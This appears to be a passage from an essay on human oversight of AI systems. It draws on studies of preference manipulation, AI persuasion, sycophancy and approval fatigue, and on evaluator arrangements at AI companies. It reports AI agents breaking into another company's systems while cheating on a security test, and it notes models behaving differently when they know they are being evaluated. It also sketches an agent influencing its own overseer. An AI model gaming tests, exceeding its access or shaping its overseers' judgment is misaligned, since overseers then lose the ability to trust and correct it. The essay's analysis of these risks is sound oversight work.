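### When the system can change what the user wants

The definition of vigilance relies on a fixed account of what is good for the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the system can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

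In the standard model, a system chooses actions to maximise a sum of rewards R(s, a, s′), where s is the present situation, a the action and s′ the situation that follows. Carroll and colleagues replace R with R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The system's actions can change θ. They call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach.

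Their example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob now rates being shown such content at −100. Once it has influenced him, he rates it at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing is worth 0, and that the system adds up his ratings as he gives them. After n steps of conspiracy content the total is

−100 + 100(n − 1)

which is 0 after two steps and 100 after three. A system that plans more than two steps ahead will therefore convert him, although he objects at the start. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple class of cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change about.

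Making a system plan less far ahead does not reliably stop it from shaping the user's judgment. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| The system should satisfy | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
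| The person at the end | Any influence is acceptable if the final person approves |
| The person at the start | The person's old preferences become locked in |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait |
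| One chosen set of preferences | Someone has to choose it |
| Everyone the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option |

A system that considers only a user's initial preferences can also influence the user. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

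The dispute about whether patients must approve of a change before or after it happens is a choice between two rows of this table, the person at the start and the person at the end. The numbers are not enough to make that choice, because the same figures would describe a good teacher if the conspiracy content were replaced with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right standard may not be identifiable from the formal structure alone. Accepting the teacher's influence but not the conspiracy system's requires a reason from outside the model, such as whether the new beliefs are true or whether the person could have resisted.

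Some choices about which version of a user should have authority are still better than others. Carroll and colleagues point out that people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self should have authority, and they hope AI systems can do so too. But a developer who says that a system "just gives users what they want" has already chosen which version of the user to follow.

They also argue that common ways of training chatbots resemble satisfying the preferences a person has after an interaction. Raters compare answers after reading them, so training rewards an answer partly for how it changed the rater's opinion. This is their interpretation of the training method, which they did not test experimentally.

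### Conditions for effective oversight, and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things an overseer needs in order to reduce risks, and compares them with a near-final version of Article 14(4) of the Act.

| Condition | What it means for the office manager | Closest requirements in Article 14(4) |
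|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can block a payment | Overseers can override the output or stop the system |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a bad payment | Overseers understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output |
| Self-control | She can pay attention and act on her decision | Overseers can decide to disregard the output and are aware of automation bias |
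| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent bad payments | Little direct equivalent |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer who meets the first three conditions in the table is morally responsible for the outcome, and that one who also has fitting intentions is effective. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree. A factory robot may need a different kind of oversight from a program that ranks university applicants.

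The conditions help identify what is damaged when a system influences its overseer. A selective summary reduces the manager's epistemic access, and an exhausting stream of requests weakens her self-control. If the agent instead persuades her that waste does not matter much, she may still understand every payment and be able to block it. Only her intentions have changed, and Article 14(4) helps least with those. Sterz and colleagues explain that the law regulates actions more than motives, although heavy fines encourage companies to comply.

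The requirement about automation bias is also weaker than it looks. Overseers need only be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system. A manager who knows that she over-relies on the agent may still do so at the end of a long day, just as patients who know that stimulation has lifted their mood still feel cheerful.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At the least demanding level, a person takes over when the system fails. A more demanding level requires the person to detect errors, and the most demanding requires the person and system together to do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. The office manager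 could be under a different illusion, because she has the means but the agent may have removed her reasons for using them. Both papers offer conceptual frameworks, so experiments would have to test whether overseers who meet the conditions prevent more harm.

### How persuasive AI systems are

The best measurements of persuasion come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

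| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them, and they still lost by 4.1 points.

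Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. This is the most worrying figure for oversight, because an overseer who would veto a proposal starts out opposed to it.

The AI system's advantage over coached debaters seems to come from the number of claims it makes. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages of about 55 words at a human pace, instead of nearly 300 words at once, it was no more persuasive than the debaters. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The restriction changed both message length and speed, so it cannot prove that the claims caused the advantage.

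Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. An overseer who reads a long, detailed report may therefore feel well informed even if the details are false.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI system raised average donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised them by 6.6 pence. The AI system's influence therefore extended to a decision that cost participants money, though at most £1.

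Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about lasting changes of belief, but less so about approvals, because an overseer often decides minutes after reading the system's case, and a payment she approves stands even if she later changes her mind.

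None of these participants was overseeing the system they talked to, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade. The experiments therefore measure how much such systems can influence volunteers discussing public policy or a charity. They do not show how often systems persuade their overseers in ordinary use, or how well a trained overseer would resist.

### Flattery, and ratings from the people it affects

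Systems can also influence people by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people received advice about a conflict with someone else. Those exposed to a sycophantic model, one that flatters or agrees too readily, were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. Yet they rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

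An exploratory analysis suggests that the flattering model was less likely to encourage people to consider the other person's point of view. If so, it influenced them by selection, leaving out a perspective that a fair-minded friend would have raised. The researchers measured what people intended to do about the conflict, and some may have been right not to apologise. But anyone who used the participants' ratings to choose the better adviser would have picked the one that made participants less willing to make peace.

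In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. An automated tool rated each conversation for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, hand over moral judgments to the assistant, or let it make decisions that should reflect their own values.

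The most common severe risk, a serious distortion of the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But even a rate of one in 5,000 would mean 2,000 cases a day for an assistant with ten million daily conversations. The risks were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health, so we can infer little from the average rate about how a system affects people who supervise it at work.

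These figures measure the potential for harm, since the researchers usually could not see what users did next. Sharma and colleagues did find some cases of actual harm, including users who sent messages the assistant had written and regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users resemble the patients who disown what they did under stimulation, although the users could reread exactly what had influenced them.

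Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risk more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a tool developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model sometimes ranked the riskier answer higher. The share of risky conversations in user feedback appeared to rise from late 2024 to late 2025. The researchers could not tell why, though the people who choose to send feedback may have changed.

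The higher approval is a measured correlation, but the claim that training on such approval makes systems more disempowering is a plausible inference. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some users may want to defer to someone, in which case their approval may not be a mistake.

### Reliance and tired overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in their position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that extended use of AI wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They draw together other people's studies and report no new experiment.

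Mitchell and colleagues describe a user who has to supervise an agent while using it to get a job done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of the tools it used faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

Suppose the office manager reviews 200 requests a day, two of them bad. Over a five-day week, she lets one bad request through if she is alert and catches 90% of them, and seven if she is tired and catches 30%. Her employer's records would show 1,000 reviewed requests in either case.

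Mitchell and colleagues connect this with an old problem in automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so operators are least prepared when they most need to step in. The newer evidence they cite includes a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. It also includes early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

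The evidence on programmers' shortcuts is close to the case in question. The essay study is much less relevant, because writing an essay is different from supervising an agent, and a difference in brain connectivity does not by itself show a loss of judgment. To test the main claim, researchers would have to follow overseers for months and measure how many planted errors they catch at the beginning and at the end.

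Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the manager's seven mistaken approvals are treated as examples of good work. The agent then proposes more such payments, and she has had even less practice in refusing them.

### AI help that improves judgment

An AI system's influence can also improve an overseer's decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which conversations with AI systems led people to give up conspiracy beliefs, and others in which such conversations led people to adopt them. In their own experiments, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. An overseer who changes her mind after talking to an accurate system may simply have learned something.

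Sterz and colleagues find the research on human oversight mixed, but they describe one form of help that improved accuracy in certain tasks. The system offers a short list of answers, rather than a single recommendation, and the list contains the correct answer with at least a stated probability. If the list has only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise a person chooses from the list. In those tasks, people and system together were more accurate when the person could not choose an answer outside the list.

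For example, suppose a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses is right 65% of the time. A system cuts the list to three and includes the right diagnosis 95% of the time, and the doctor then picks it in 80% of the cases where it is there. The doctor is now right 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.8), but cannot be right in the 5% of cases where the system has removed the right diagnosis.

The list influences the doctor by selection, just as the one-page summary influences the office manager. But the hospital can check the 95% against past cases in which the diagnosis is known, without asking the doctor whether the list was helpful. The manager's employer could similarly compare a sample of summaries with the full records, provided that whoever compares them reads the records before the summaries.

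## Which clinical safeguards carry over to AI oversight

A manager who reads the full records before seeing the agent's summary does much the same as a patient who decides with the stimulator off before deciding with it on. The other clinical safeguards also have counterparts, but each depends on conditions that may not hold for an AI system.

| Clinical safeguard | What it needs | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
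|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing decisions with stimulation on and off | An "off" state in which the person can still judge | A verdict formed without the AI's help | Skills may fade with long use |
| Self-binding directive | Clear signs, and other people to act on them | A stop condition fixed before deployment | The company may be free to rewrite it |
| Independent check | Access, and a judgment the device has not shaped | An outside evaluator | The company grants the access, and the evaluator may use the same AI |

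### A verdict before the AI's advice

Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The office manager should therefore write down whether she would approve a payment, and why, before she reads the agent's case for it. She can still change her mind, but her employer will have a record of both answers.

The employer should look at which decisions changed, because a rise in average accuracy can hide a weaker veto. Suppose 10 of 100 payments are bad. On her own, the manager rejects seven of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 22 good ones, so she is right 75 times. After reading the agent's advice, she rejects only four bad payments and four good ones, so she is right 90 times but approves six bad payments instead of three. If approving a bad payment costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, her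 mistakes now cost more (64 units instead of 52).

Comparing a manager's judgment with and without the AI agent is easier than comparing a patient's judgment with stimulation on and off. Turning off stimulation can bring back the patient's tremor, but the manager can work without the agent for an hour with no such effect. A colleague who has never used the agent can also judge the same invoice, whereas only the patient can say how a stimulation setting feels.

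Long reliance is harder to undo. In the persuasion experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded some months later, but lost skills may not return as easily. Mitchell and colleagues worry especially about people who learn a task with AI, because they may never learn enough to take over. A manager who learned her job alongside the agent has no earlier judgment to return to. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff and preserving their skills. An employer could preserve managers' skills by having each of them judge some payments alone every week, starting in their first month.

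If the agent reviews 50,000 transactions overnight, no manager can judge them all unaided. She can judge only a sample, and someone other than the agent should choose it.

### Stop conditions and who enforces them

A self-binding directive relies on people other than the patient to recognise the signs of illness and act. An employer could similarly decide, before deploying an AI agent, that the agent will lose access to the bank account if an audit finds three bad payments in a month. Only a finance director who does not work with the agent could restore it. The employer can use a sensitive trigger because a false alarm would delay some invoices, whereas a false alarm under a directive could put a patient in hospital. The accounts program could even cut off the agent automatically, since this would not involve treating anyone against their will.

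A stop condition is much weaker if the party it binds can rewrite it. In September 2023, Anthropic published a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that required stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

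Anthropic (2026) says its tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. It adds that governments had acted slowly and that some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

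The new policy replaces the pledge with public goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding and with risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review the reports in some circumstances. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguards, but turned some planned ones into recommendations for the whole industry.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He disagrees that the old policy was a case of "binding ourselves to the mast", because Anthropic could always revise it, but he accepts that the company is responsible for giving that impression. He thinks rigid promises can commit a company to measures that turn out to do little for safety, and can encourage staff to satisfy only the letter of a rule. He also felt that the old requirements put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments.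 Any stop condition creates this pressure, because a company that must halt when it finds a danger has an incentive not to find one.

Critics answered Karnofsky in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and argued that a promise to pause is not a commitment if the company can change it at any time. Another said the change broke a promise that people had relied on when choosing their careers. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some outsiders now regard AI companies' safety commitments as worthless.

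The dispute concerns commercial and political pressure, not an AI system's influence on its makers, so the case bears only on enforcement. Under Gergel and Owen's model, patients with capacity may revoke a directive, and Anthropic revised its policy openly and gave reasons. But a directive loses much of its value if the pressure it was meant to withstand becomes a reason to cancel it. Competition was foreseeable in 2023. The early proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped METR develop, suggested an escape clause in case less careful developers rushed ahead. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

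The unclear test results are a better reason for revision, because the company could learn about them only by testing. But they justify clarifying the trigger for the pause more than dropping the pause. A policy can specify in advance what happens when the evidence is ambiguous. If the estimated chance of serious harm is 20%, a company must stop under a rule that requires it to show the chance is below 5%, but may continue under a rule that requires someone to show it is above 50%. Karnofsky would reply that a pause by one company may achieve little while others continue. That may be true, but it is a reason for a regulator, which could also enforce the condition, to impose it on all of them.

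### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development, and that outside evaluators would need to work inside the company developing the model, with access like an employee's.

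In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks as saying that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication of the results. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

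Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* give some of the conditions.

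| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

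Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say that OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. No assessor can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the promise has not been met.

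Relatives can tell a clinician what happens between visits, and employees can do the same for an evaluator if they feel safe talking. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more cautious about talking to evaluators.

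Financial ties can also compromise oversight. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But the first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties.

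Evaluators can still disagree publicly with a company that gives them access. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR said that a survey on how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk. But METR could not make Anthropic act on its findings. In this respect, embedded evaluators resemble a worried relative more than the Victorian tribunal, which can refuse to allow an operation.

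### Reviewers who rely on the same model

Several evaluators provide much less protection if they all get their information from one AI model. Suppose each of three evaluators misses a dangerous fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³).

Now suppose that they read summaries by the same model, which leaves out the fault 15% of the time. When the summary does mention it, each reviewer overlooks it about 6% of the time. Each still misses the fault about 20% of the time, so their individual records look the same as before. But the chance that all three miss it is now

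0.15 + 0.85 × 0.06³ ≈ 0.15.

Adding a hundred more reviewers would not reduce the figure below 15%, because none of them can notice what the model left out. The brother who lives abroad has the same limitation, since he knows only what the patient tells him.

Reviewers may have little choice about using AI. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators at least disclosed this, so readers could take it into account.

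Using different models would help if they make different mistakes, but models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. It is more reliable for one reviewer to read a random sample of the original records before anyone reads a summary. If a fault appears in 2% of the records, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). If it appears in only one record in 10,000, the chance is about 1.5%, so reviewers will still need software to search for rare faults.

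### Where the comparison breaks down

An ordinary stimulator has no aim and delivers the same current whatever the patient says about it. It does not learn which questions the psychiatrist asks. But developers may train an AI system on its overseer's approval. If the manager always checks the amount of a payment but never the supplier's address, training will penalise wrong amounts but not wrong addresses. Her checks therefore become less informative the longer developers use them for training, so some checks should stay out of the training data.

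An AI system may also behave differently during a test. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects what they do. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to learn much from such results about untested settings. A stimulator can also seem fine in the clinic and cause trouble at home, but it does not change its behavior because it is being examined.

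Designers could try to remove the system's incentive to influence the overseer's answer. Carey and Everitt discuss a method called utility indifference. Suppose a system's expected score is 10 if it continues and 2 if the overseer stops it. The designer adds 8 points whenever the overseer stops it, so the system gains nothing by talking her out of it. But it also gains nothing by telling her what she needs to know, or by keeping a stop button working if the button has no other use. A later version fixes the problem with the button but still gives the system no incentive to inform her. Such a system would be more like a stimulator, in that it would gain nothing by changing the overseer's answer but could still distort it by accident.

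The device also doesn't alter the clinician's judgment. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs, another looks for patterns over weeks and a third enforces the rules. If all three ask the same AI system what happened, it influences every layer. But an organisation can keep one of them from using the system or replace an overseer who has come to rely on it too much, whereas a patient can't hand the decision to someone whose judgment the device hasn't altered.

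Stimulation changes a patient's mind without giving a reason, but an AI agent can give one. If the manager first rejects a payment and then approves it because the agent points to a clause in the contract, she can check the contract. The agent may be right, so a difference between her unaided and aided verdicts does not by itself indicate a problem. Her employer should ask which claim changed her mind and whether it is true.

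Checking claims has limits, especially since AI systems seem to persuade partly by making many of them. If one of 30 claims is false and the manager checks five at random, she has only a one in six chance of finding it. She would do better to check the claims that would change her decision if they were false. When the influence comes from flattery or fatigue, there is no claim to check. These cases are the most similar to stimulation, and an unaided verdict is most useful in them.

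### An AI system that stimulates its own overseer

Both kinds of influence could also affect the same person. For example, the office manager might have a stimulator for depression, and the agent whose payments she approves might also set its current.

A limited version of this arrangement already exists. In the 2021 depression trial, a controller adjusted a woman's stimulation, and she could withdraw her consent to it. But the controller followed a fixed threshold, and she oversaw only her own treatment. None of the closed-loop depression and OCD trials described earlier had an AI system set the stimulation of someone who supervised its other work.

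The full version would be harder to detect than either influence alone. Suppose the manager uses the earlier formula and approves a payment if its benefit b is greater than w · p · L, where w is the weight she gives a loss, p is its probability and L is its size. Again, let b = 10 and L = 50.

| Influence | w | p | w · p · L | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.30 | 15 | Reject |
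| The agent's argument | 1 | 0.25 | 12.5 | Reject |
| A change in current | 0.75 | 0.30 | 11.25 | Reject |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.25 | 9.4 | Approve |

An auditor who tested the argument on people without implants would find that they still reject the payment, and a psychiatrist who tested the current without the argument would find the same. The user's decision changes only when the two are combined, so each expert could honestly report that the part they tested was harmless.

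The clinical safeguards would also depend on the system they were meant to check. To get the user's unaided judgment, someone would have to remove the agent's advice and let the effects of the stimulation wear off, but the agent controls the current and may keep the log. The user might find a working stop button hard to press if stopping brought back her depression. Under Carey and Everitt's caution condition, that difficulty would count against the system, though their definition allows some changes to her mood.

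The simplest protection is to separate the two roles. A device that treats the manager's depression should receive no information about which payments she approves, and her clinicians should be able to change or stop it without going through the agent. Someone whose mood the agent does not control should approve its payments. She could then keep a treatment that helps her without having to prove that it influences none of her decisions at work.
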